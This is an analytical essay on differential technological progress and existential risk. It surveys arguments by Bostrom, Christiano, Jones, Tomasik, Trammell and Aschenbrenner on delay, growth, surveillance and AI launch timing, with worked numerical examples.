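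Whether work to improve civilisation's long-term future reduces existential risk depends on how that risk is defined. A civilisation that settles permanently for 30% of the best it could have achieved has lost most of its potential. By Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, even if everyone is comfortable and nobody notices the loss. Under this definition, work that makes such an outcome less likely reduces existential risk, so it is differential progress.

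MacAskill and Trammell define an existential catastrophe more narrowly than Bostrom does, as a near-total loss of value, so for them the same civilisation has survived but failed to flourish. Their category of not surviving is still wider than extinction. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that it includes anything that, in the near term, locks humanity into a future of almost no value. A permanent tyranny could count if life under it were bad enough. The two definitions differ over the wide range of futures with a value between almost nothing and half.

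Placing the line at half has some strange results. A reform that raises the value of a permanent future from 10% to 45% of its potential makes that future more than four times as good, but it is still an existential catastrophe because most of the potential is lost. A much smaller reform that raises the value from 45% to 55% prevents an existential catastrophe. A reform that raises it from 60% to 90% adds three times as much value as the smaller reform but doesn't reduce existential risk at all.

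Bostrom's definition is a better compromise for this purpose than counting every permanent shortfall as an existential loss. Under his definition, a secure but miserable future is a disaster, but some improvements have nothing to do with avoiding one. Under the broader definition, all of MacAskill's work on flourishing would qualify as risk reduction, but so would anything else that permanently improved the future, and "risk-reducing" would mean little more than "good in the long run".

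Even under the widest definition of existential catastrophe, neither Petrov's decision nor the nets would count as differential progress. Nobody doubts that a nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe, but his decision made no lasting change to the world's defences. The nets do good by preventing deaths now, and redefining humanity's long-term potential doesn't change that.

### Does everything good count a little?

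Differential progress can be treated as a standard for evaluating actions, although the distinction so far has assumed that it is a class that each action is either in or out of. In a discussion under Christiano's 2014 essay, a reader listed some projects that seemed to be attempts at differential progress and asked whether the list was right. It included a forecasting project, lobbying for regulation of biotechnology and nanotechnology, AI safety research, and animal rights activism that tries to widen people's moral concern. The reply was that most good things people do affect differential progress in one way or another, that it's "just a different standard for evaluation", and that the listed projects merely stood out as contributing particularly to it.

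On this view, every action has a score for its effect on the balance between risk-reducing and risk-increasing developments, alongside whatever else it does. The score for distributing malaria bed nets may be close to zero, but there is no reason to expect it to be exactly zero.

This way of thinking catches things that a list of typical projects would miss. The same reply suggested that most improvement in institutions comes from people inside organisations who try to make them run better, with economists and other social scientists a distant second, and that these insiders' improvements then spread through society. A good administrator may therefore contribute to differential progress without having heard of the idea.

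But even on the reply's view, a good action isn't always differential progress, because its score can be negative. The reply includes a guess that progress in the hard sciences is on average net negative by this standard, while progress in the social sciences is net positive. That guess is contestable, but if it is right, many chemists and physicists do work that improves people's lives and still scores negatively. Most good actions affect differential progress without being differential progress themselves.

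An action's score also depends on what is being measured. Petrov's may be among the highest in history if the score measures any reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, but it is roughly zero if the score measures lasting changes in the mix of developments. Calling differential progress a standard doesn't settle which of these to measure, so the answer still depends on how "development" is defined.

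The harder problem is that nobody can measure how most actions affect the risk of human extinction. About eight billion people are alive today, so a one-in-a-million change in that risk amounts to about 8,000 lives on average, even if we ignore future generations. That is roughly an eighth of the 67,000 deaths that GiveWell expects its Congo grant to avert. If the grant also changed the risk by about one in 120,000, this side effect would matter as much as the grant's purpose, but no one has a method that could detect an effect of that size or tell whether it was good or bad.

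The reply is therefore right in principle, but a funder still needs the rougher distinction between actions that count as differential progress and actions that don't. In practice, the label is useful for actions whose expected effect on risk is large and clear enough to be a reason for doing them, such as developing a vaccine against an engineered virus. The case for mosquito nets is that they prevent children from dying of malaria, and adding a speculative claim about extinction would only weaken it.

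## Differential progress that is not good on balance

In a post for Convergence Analysis, Aird describes how differential progress can do more harm than good. His example is slowing down a technology that is "incredibly slightly risky" and would make people alive today much better off. Those people may lose more from the delay than anyone gains in safety.

### How slight is slight enough?

Suppose, for illustration, that the technology is a medical treatment that would save a million lives a year. It carries a tiny chance of causing human extinction, and a regulator is considering a one-year delay for safety tests. The delay costs a million lives. Extinction would kill the eight billion people alive now, so the delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of extinction by

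1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000.

If the treatment's entire risk is 1 in 100,000, the regulator should not delay it, even if the tests would remove that risk completely. The tests would save 80,000 lives on average, but a million people would die because of the delay.

But extinction would also prevent future generations from living. If a trillion future people count as much as people alive now, the threshold drops to about 1 in a million, and the same tests save about ten million lives on average. Counting future people turns the delay from a bad idea into an excellent one, even though the treatment is the same.

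Many people would give future lives some weight, but less than they give to people who already exist:

| Weight on each of a trillion future lives | The delay must cut the chance of extinction by more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 18,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 108,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,008,000 |

For a treatment with a risk of 1 in 100,000, the tests become worthwhile at a weight of about 9%. The regulator cannot determine by experiment whether 9% is too high. Two regulators can therefore agree on every fact about the treatment and still disagree about whether to delay it.

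If we count a quadrillion future people, the threshold is about one in a billion, and almost any story about how the treatment might go wrong would justify the delay. But almost any story about how the delay might be dangerous, perhaps because the treatment would have helped doctors contain a pandemic, would justify going ahead. The decision then depends on whether an effect far too small to measure is positive or negative.

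The delay also has to reduce the risk rather than postpone it. If nobody learns anything from the tests and the treatment arrives a year later with the same risk, a million people have died and the only benefit is one more year without the danger.

### Growth against extinction

The regulator must weigh one year's patients against everyone who might live later. The calculation changes if caution also deprives later generations of something. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) studied a case like this, asking how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for much faster economic growth. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

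In Jones's first model, each year of using an advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that any survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever.

How bad a 1% chance of death is depends on how much people value being alive. For the United States, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. People should keep using the AI as long as

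yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so this value rises from six. Once it reaches ten, they should stop.

When that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, which economists call logarithmic utility, people should continue for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer, but would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead levels off towards a ceiling, they should stop much sooner. On a standard version of this assumption, that is after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead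 of 1%, the cost starts at 12%, so they should never use the AI on either assumption.

In the second model, people either adopt the AI and face a single risk of extinction or never adopt it. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculated the highest risk at which adopting the AI would still increase total welfare. In the table, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as consumption rises. A γ of 1 is the logarithmic case, and wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is higher.

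| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Suppose γ is 2, the AI would bring 10% growth, and the true risk is 3%. A permanent ban would then remove a 3% chance of extinction but still leave people worse off by Jones's measure. Aird's example has the same combination, but the risk here is not incredibly slight.

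Once wellbeing has a ceiling, more money does little to raise the acceptable risk of extinction. At a γ of 2, even infinite consumption raises it only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises it to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", because someone who avoids dying of cancer gains what someone killed in a catastrophe loses.

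Giving more weight to the future does not always favour caution, because a permanent ban would also deprive future people of AI's benefits. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, discounting the future less cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the AI does not improve health. But if the AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. Jones was concerned that this result might depend on his assumption of a constant birth rate, under which a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, he found that doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

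These figures are weak evidence against a temporary delay, which is what differential progress usually involves. Jones left out the option of making the AI safer first, and he acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, by Tom Houlden, adds a pause to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that some pause is best in certain cases the original had missed.

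Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, so they should accept less risk than his table suggests.

### If only existing people count

In chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that the case for caution is weaker on a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Nearly all of them will die within a century anyway, so they have more reason to develop a dangerous technology quickly if it might let them live longer.

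Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, put numbers on this argument for AI far more capable than humans. He compares launching such a system to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as

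(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

At a risk just below 97%, everyone would almost certainly die at once, and the average lifespan is longer only because people live so long in the few cases where they survive. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Some of his later models account for this reluctance and favour somewhat longer delays.

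The choice between launching now and never launching also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If a successful launch would prevent nearly all of those deaths, then by the break-even calculation above, a one-year delay must cut the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, counting only people alive now. If a trillion future lives count fully, a cut of about 0.006 percentage points is enough.

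Bostrom's timing models account for each person's chance of dying before the launch of superintelligence. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay varies widely with the inputs. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50% instead, it is more than nine years. If the risk is 50% and safety work achieves nothing, people should launch immediately, or never launch if they discount future years of life by 3% annually.

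Even on this view, some delays are good for the people who have to wait. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a powerful system is built, when researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

Delay also harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose from a launch and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would usually favour launching sooner. In Jones's first model, too, poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A delay that looks prudent to a healthy 35-year-old professional may mean that an 80-year-old patient dies before a launch can help her.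 That is a serious harm, although she may also care about her grandchildren's survival.

Bostrom does not claim that the best date for existing people is the best date overall. He deliberately left out future generations, for whom the risk of extinction matters much more. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) instead aims to maximise humanity's chance of surviving both the launch and every other danger in the meantime. By that measure, waiting another year is worthwhile only if safety research reduces the risk of a bad launch by more than the risk that something else destroys humanity during that year. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational, even by this measure, to accept a launch risk of a few per cent.

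### When survival is not the goal

Jones and Bostrom both assume that humanity's survival is good, and they disagree with more cautious writers about how much to sacrifice for it. Tomasik, who gives priority to reducing suffering, is less sure that survival is good. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he objects that disaster shelters would make space colonisation more likely without making the colonists more humane.

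In MacAskill and Trammell's formula, S × F, S is the chance of survival and F is the value of what follows. If F is negative, raising S makes the expected outcome worse. A shelter can then be differential progress in the usual sense and still be harmful by Tomasik's standards, even if it costs nothing.

Tomasik uses shelters to show how even education can work against him. Suppose the amount of work on shelters is proportional to the number of people who support them minus the number who oppose them. At first there are ten supporters and one opponent, a difference of nine. Education then makes both groups a hundred times larger, so there are 1,000 supporters and 100 opponents, a difference of 900. Work on shelters has grown a hundredfold, even though the opponents have gained 99 allies.

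This happens because the example compares absolute numbers. In an election, the opponents would have had one vote in eleven before and after the education, so it would not have hurt them. Education could also change people's minds, but with 1,000 supporters, there would need to be 991 opponents to bring the difference back to nine.

Tomasik regards shelters as an exception, and he thinks wisdom usually helps people even when their values conflict. He imagines a Stone Age tribe that loves untouched nature living next to one that wants to develop the land. If neither learns anything new, the first tribe gets its way by default, so it could lose if both become wiser. But wiser tribes might also agree to modest development with some land protected, instead of fighting a war. Shelter builders and people like Tomasik could try a similar bargain, in which the builders also support work to make a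 surviving civilisation more humane. This would answer part of his objection, unless he expects space colonisation to be terrible whatever the colonists believe.

### Watching everyone

Other critics want humanity to survive but object to what governments might do to protect it. Their usual example is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies. A black ball, which nobody has drawn so far, is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

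Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if research continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and at least a few people want to cause destruction. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

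In one of his scenarios, "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear explosion with simple materials. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, there would be 8,000 attackers. Ordinary policing mostly catches people after they have committed a crime, which would be too late.

Bostrom therefore considers much stronger global governance and preventive policing. In the most detailed version, everyone wears a device that continuously records sound and video, software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and police intervene before an attack. He also mentions locking people up whenever unreliable indicators suggest more than a 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city.

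A simple count of lives would support that last policy, because a 1% chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, while imprisonment takes away one person's freedom. But about 99 of every hundred prisoners at the 1% threshold would never have attempted an attack. A lasting system of this kind would be differential progress on Aird's definition if it lowered risk overall, yet most people would think it gravely wrong to imprison so many innocent people.

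Bostrom replies that the hypothesis gives people a reason to want stronger surveillance and global governance, but that he is not recommending the system all things considered. Other reasons could outweigh this one, and the hypothesis might be false. His critics argue that a world government with such powers could kill or oppress people on an enormous scale, and that it might itself be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove it. They therefore question whether surveillance lowers risk at all.

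Another answer is that good defences reduce the need for surveillance. If vaccines and protective masks are cheap and effective enough, governments don't have to watch every biologist. This is a strong reason to develop protective technologies early, even for people who care more about liberty than about extinction. But it doesn't help with easy nukes, because there is no comparable defence against a nuclear explosion.

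A commenter on Christiano's 2014 essay suggested a cruder "scorched earth" strategy. If the world becomes dangerous once individuals are rich enough to destroy it, people could burn resources now to keep the future poorer and safer. A more selective version would destroy only the assets that future attackers might use. The commenter's examples included enriched uranium, private islands and old churches. Another reader objected that the destruction could never be undone, but conceded that people can find ways around ordinary regulation.

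The selective version is sensible for uranium, which governments already try to control. The general version would impoverish billions of people to restrain a few, and it would destroy money that could have paid for vaccines. In some growth models, slower growth also prolongs the danger. Christiano was uneasy about much milder measures. He wrote in the essay that substantially slower growth comes at the expense of people alive today and their children, and that hurting them to serve the greater good troubled him in the same way as hurting people around him for personal advantage. This worry would remain even if the benefits exceeded the costs.

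Nielsen wants society to put safer technology first "while preserving liberal values", and thinks this is easiest when customers face the danger themselves. Three de Havilland Comets, among the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft because passengers would not fly in dangerous ones. Nobody had to monitor the public or ban aviation. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on other people or takes decades to appear, and for those cases Nielsen considers options such as taxes on risky activities.

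Nielsen admits that he has not specified which liberal values should be beyond compromise. An absolute freedom to publish, for example, would prevent a government from stopping a scientist who wants to post instructions for a deadly virus, but limiting that freedom would require officials to decide what scientists may publish, a power they could abuse. He also points out that responding to dangerous technology with more technology gives power to the people who understand technology, which everyone else may not welcome.

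Aird tentatively prefers advancing protective developments to blocking dangerous ones. People generally like new technology and access to knowledge, so restrictions provoke more opposition, and he thinks past bans on research have a patchy record. A vaccine programme might also produce other useful medicines, whereas a restriction on biology might delay them. In a recent paper, Bostrom lists similar dangers of a pause on AI, such as driving the work underground or into military programmes, or leaving behind a powerful apparatus of control.

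This preference removes most of the objectionable cases, but some dangers have no protective technology to advance. For those, the best reply to the critics is Aird's distinction between reducing risk and doing good. A policy that counts as differential progress has one point in its favour, but someone can accept that and still reject the policy because it violates people's rights.

### The next best use of the money

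A project can avoid all these problems and still be a poor choice because the money would do more good elsewhere. Tomasik makes this argument about economic growth. Even if faster growth were good for the long-term future, he doubts that promoting it would usually be the most cost-effective option, since businesses and governments already have strong reasons to pursue it.

Suppose a foundation can spend $100 million on a safety project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in ten million. The project harms nobody, and on average it saves 800 of the people alive today. GiveWell estimates that its bed net grant in the Congo prevents one death for every $4,100 spent. At that rate, $100 million would prevent about 24,000 deaths. A foundation that cares only about people alive today should buy the nets instead.

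If a trillion future lives count equally, the safety project saves about 100,000 lives on average and does more good than the nets. But if another safety project costs the same and cuts the risk by one in a million, it does ten times as much good as the first, whether or not future people count. The foundation should then fund the second project, even though the first is also differential progress and would do more good than harm.

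## Faster progress in general compared with a change in its direction

A foundation could try to speed up progress in general, for example by funding basic science or campaigning for economic growth. The usual argument for this is that technological, economic and social progress have made people much better off and helped societies cope with their problems, so getting more progress sooner should be very valuable. In his 2014 essay, Christiano argued that this reasoning fails for anyone who cares about the distant future. He thought differential intellectual progress matters about ten times as much as intellectual progress in general.

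He conceded that if only the next hundred years mattered, or perhaps even the next five hundred, the benefits of faster progress would probably outweigh everything else. But he values the welfare of individual future people nearly as much as that of people alive now, and most of the people who will ever live may live long after the next five hundred years.

He then asked why progress and welfare have gone together. Better technology improves life for the people who have it and makes the next round of technology easier to develop. This explains the historical record, so the record is not evidence of a further benefit to people a million years from now. To find out whether they benefit, we have to ask whether the same mechanism extends that far.

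Christiano thinks faster progress in general doesn't make the long-run future better, because growth has to stop long before humanity does. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 400 million times larger after a thousand years. After ten thousand years it would be about 10^86 times larger, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Progress must eventually slow almost to a stop, and everyone born after that lives in what Christiano calls a "saturated" world. Their lives are no better if their ancestors reached it a year earlier. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, he wrote, the nineteenth century would have been more fun, but afterwards the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

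Speed would still matter to these distant people if it changed the odds that humanity survives long enough for them to exist. Christiano's last premise is that humans create almost all the threats to their survival, and that these threats arrive with new technology. Faster progress makes people better at coping with them, but brings them forward at "almost the same rate". He concluded that, in the long run, how quickly people learn to solve these problems relative to how quickly they learn to create them matters much more than the overall speed of progress.

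### A ten-year window

Suppose that, in the earlier vaccine example, the technique for making the virus arrives in year 20 and the vaccine in year 30, with a 1% chance of a release each year in between. If a release would destroy civilisation, the total risk over those ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.56%.

| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Exposure window | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
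| None | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years | 9.56% |
| Everything one year earlier | Year 19 | Year 29 | 10 years | 9.56% |
| Only the protection one year earlier | Year 20 | Year 29 | 9 years | 8.65% |
| Only the danger one year later | Year 21 | Year 30 | 9 years | 8.65% |
| Only the danger one year earlier | Year 19 | Year 30 | 11 years | 10.47% |
| Everything 10% faster | Year 18.2 | Year 27.3 | 9.1 years | 8.73% |

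Moving everything one year earlier spares humanity one year of exposure to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, a risk that Christiano put below 0.01% a year, but it does not change the risk from the virus. Moving only the vaccine earlier cuts the total risk by 0.91 percentage points, about ninety times as much.

The last row is less favourable to Christiano. If all progress runs 10% faster for the whole period, people also get through the dangerous years faster, and the total risk falls almost as much as when the vaccine arrives a year early. But this requires every field to progress 10% faster for 27 years, whereas getting the vaccine a year early requires only the work on that vaccine to go about 3% faster.

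The timing of a one-off leap also matters, because a leap removes whatever risk people would have faced during the time they skip. The leap in the table happens before the danger arrives, so it skips a safe year. If it happened in year 25, when laboratories already had the technique, the vaccine would arrive in year 29 and the window would shrink to nine years. Christiano could treat this reduction in risk as minor because he believed humanity could barely do itself permanent harm yet, with the possible exceptions of climate change and a particularly bad nuclear war. Someone who thinks today's arsenals and laboratories are already very dangerous should value speed more than he does.

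The risk in this example is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished it from step risk, also called transition risk, which comes from making a particular change. Suppose that instead of a virus, the danger is an experiment with a 9.56% chance of destroying the world the first time anyone runs it. If everything goes 10% faster, somebody runs the experiment in year 18 instead of year 20, but the chance of disaster is still 9.56%. To lower it, people have to make the experiment safer or decide not to run it.

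Nuclear weapons have involved both kinds of risk. Before the first test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a danger of that one step. The danger of nuclear war has lasted ever since, and grows with every year the weapons stay on alert.

### Asteroids and distant galaxies

A commenter under Christiano's essay objected that the timing of some dangers doesn't depend on progress. The examples were asteroids, supervolcanoes and possibly contact with aliens. Humanity's chances in such an event depend on how advanced it is when the event happens. If the risk of such an event is 0.01% a year and progress continues for another thousand years, there is nearly a 10% chance that one will happen while progress still makes a difference.

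Christiano replied that the length of this period does not affect the value of speed. Suppose humanity will eventually become safe from asteroids. If all progress comes one year earlier, humanity avoids one year of asteroid risk, whether safety was a hundred or ten thousand years away.

The natural risk in one year is probably far below Christiano's 0.01%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate of less than 1 in 870,000 a year, nearly ninety times lower, which researchers derived from the record of large natural catastrophes and the typical survival of other mammal species. The estimate does not settle how large the risk from aliens is, but Christiano thought it was negligible because, over hundreds of millions of years, they would have to first turn up in the brief period when a little more progress would help.

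Even someone who worries mainly about asteroids would do better to reduce that risk directly than to speed up general progress. Speeding up all progress by 1% for a year brings it forward by a hundredth of a year, which removes a hundredth of one year's natural risk. Cutting this year's natural risk by 1% removes the same amount. The world already devotes enormous resources to general progress and very little to surviving an asteroid or a volcanic winter, so Christiano thought it would be surprising if money spent on general progress reduced natural risk more than money spent on preparing for such disasters.

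The commenter also questioned whether people can steer progress. People have often sped it up, but the commenter knew of no clear case in which extra effort had changed its direction for the better, and doubted that anyone could reliably recognise a better direction. Christiano answered that steering needs to achieve very little to beat a gain of 0.01%. He suggested that someone with no better idea could save the money and spend it on reducing risk later, and he thought research on improving institutions and human decision-making would easily do better than 0.01%. This is a good argument that steering would be worth more if it worked, but it doesn't show that people can steer, and if they can't, even a tiny gain from speed is the better choice.

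The argument from saturation also has a gap. If the saturated world is wonderful, getting there a year sooner might mean an extra year of it. Bostrom calls the loss from delay "astronomical waste", because the resources a future civilisation could reach in space are shrinking even while nobody uses them. A few months of a vast civilisation might be worth more than the next 500 years of ours.

Christiano accepts that this could in principle have made speed more important than safety, but he thinks it doesn't, because only a tiny fraction of the resources is lost each year. Suppose each year of delay loses one ten-billionth of what humanity could ever achieve. Arriving a year sooner is then worth as much as cutting the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. Getting the vaccine a year early, in the example above, is worth about 90 million times as much. So people who are moved by the size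 of the possible future have much more reason to protect it than to try to reach it sooner.

### Being rich and getting rich quickly

In *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk*, Holden Karnofsky (2013), a co-founder of GiveWell, defended making global development slightly or moderately faster on grounds of safety. He agreed that development creates dangers, but thought it also brings the remedies closer, so that less time passes between a danger and the developments that control it, as in the last row of the table. For example, faster development might let someone design a pandemic sooner, but it would also bring forward the technology and money to deal with one. It might even improve mental health around the world and leave fewer people who want to cause a disaster.

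He also expected many of the worst risks to be ones nobody has thought of yet. A targeted programme can't prepare for those, whereas a richer and more capable society would be better at noticing and handling them. This is his best argument, because the model above assumes that people know which danger is coming and which protection to speed up.

Karnofsky accepted that slower development could be safer if people had identified a danger in advance and had a promising plan that would take time to carry out. When he wrote the post, he knew of no compelling example.

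However, most of the benefits he described come from being rich, and the world will eventually be rich whether it grows quickly or slowly. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argues that what matters is how wise the world is when it reaches a given level of wealth. Suppose that a dangerous form of AI becomes possible once the world economy has doubled. That takes 35 years at 2% annual growth and less than 18 at 4%. If wisdom depends only on wealth, the world is equally ready in both cases. But if wisdom also takes time, perhaps because countries need years to negotiate treaties and learn to trust them, slower growth gives people 17 more years to prepare.

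Tomasik offers some analogies for the second possibility. Crystals have fewer defects when they grow slowly. Similarly, if people in the Middle Ages had advanced quickly to the verge of building general AI, their institutions and beliefs would have improved quickly too, but he doubts this would have made up for the centuries of political and philosophical development they skipped. The analogies are suggestive, but the way crystals grow isn't evidence of how societies learn.

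Tomasik also lists reasons to think the opposite. The world is fairly peaceful by historical standards, and it might become less so during a long wait. Growth may itself promote peace, because it lets people gain without taking from one another, which is harder in a stagnant economy. Tomasik quotes Shulman's observation that growth in income per person, as well as its level, is associated with liberal values, stable democracy and peace. The arrival of AI might also not depend on the economy doubling first. If slow growth led to a war, an arms race might bring AI sooner. Tomasik says the overall effect is unclear.

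Christiano made the same distinction between wealth and the speed at which people acquire it. He granted that some evidence suggests faster progress makes people nicer, but he considered the idea fairly speculative. The idea is hard to test against history because countries that grew quickly also differed in many other ways.

### A model in which speed is safer

Trammell, an economist at Oxford, and Aschenbrenner, of the investment firm Situational Awareness, have made the most careful formal case that faster progress lowers existential risk. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of a man-made catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through each level of technology once, so

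cumulative risk = the sum, over all levels of technology, of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there),

and the chance that humanity survives forever is e^(−cumulative risk).

Faster progress reduces the years spent at each level of development and leaves the yearly risk at that level unchanged. Total risk therefore can't go up, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. People reach the dangerous levels sooner, so the coming decades may be riskier, but they also leave those levels sooner.

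Survival is possible in this model only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero, fast enough for the sum of the yearly risks to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain and a temporary speed-up makes no difference, although permanently faster growth might make survival possible. Permanent stagnation always ends in catastrophe, because even a small constant risk accumulates. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 63% within a thousand years and keeps approaching 100%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. That world might be safer than ours, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in war.

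This result holds only if everything that affects risk, including the protection, speeds up together, which limits its apparent conflict with Christiano. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what happens otherwise, which expresses Tomasik's worry mathematically. Suppose the yearly risk at time t is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = 1/(1 + t)². The falling x represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving forever. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero.

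Their next model has no fixed schedule. Society chooses how much of its potential consumption to give up for safety, and

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β,

where x is now the share of potential consumption that people actually consume. The exponent α is positive, so better technology always makes the world more dangerous if people do nothing about it. The exponent β is larger than both α and 1. This means that a society can reduce risk if it keeps its consumption level and spends all its additional wealth on safety, though each further sacrifice achieves less than the one before.

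When people are poor, they consume everything they can and the risk rises. As they get richer, they care more about safety, as in the models by Jones, so they spend more on it and the risk eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use to describe pollution that rises and then falls as a country gets richer. The risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever only if γ, which is again the rate at which an extra dollar loses its value, is greater than 1.

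Faster progress now helps in two ways. People spend less time at each level of technology, and they take more care because they expect a more valuable future. This holds even if the people in charge care fairly little about the distant future.

In the numerical example, the risk today is 0.1% a year and keeps rising for about 25 years before falling. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and it would rise by about 0.7 percentage points if all technology suddenly moved ten years ahead. These numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the 0.1% from an often-cited figure and chose some of the other values to make the curve easy to see.

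Even so, 0.7 points is a small gain for moving the entire world ten years ahead. The jump removes about 2.6% of the cumulative risk in the example, so safety work that made every future year 2.6% less risky would achieve the same. Nobody knows what either would take, but the safety work sounds much more feasible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also write that supporting vaccines while discouraging techniques for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would. They therefore agree with Christiano about direction and disagree mainly about whether speed helps at all.

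The case for speed is weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of research raised to the power ζ. If researchers work twice as fast and finish in half the time, the total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk at any speed, so the total doesn't change. When ζ is ½, the total falls by 29%. When ζ is 2, perhaps because hurried laboratories make more mistakes, the total doubles.

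Good policy can make faster progress the safer option if one safety measure covers many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses costs the same whether ten laboratories are working or twenty, so the total cost is lower if they do all the dangerous work in a short period. Working faster brings no such saving on protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous.

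### How much depends on good policy?

The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) presents the result as a rate of technological growth that minimises risk, and finds that this rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which they have to trade wealth against safety. The result is abstract and doesn't show whether the world's growth is above or below that rate.

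Some readers have taken Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument as a case against slowing anything down. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business executives, quotes their explanation that the safest growth rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk, then concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." The quoted passage supports only the claim that permanent stagnation is not the safest policy. It doesn't cover a two-year pause on one dangerous technique while work on a vaccine continues, because that is a change of direction. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that they are not arguing against regulation, since growth reduces risk in their model largely by making regulation strict sooner.

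The weakest part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is the assumption that policy is optimal, or at least will be one day. They cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by ordinary economic standards. If this continues, a richer world may not be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

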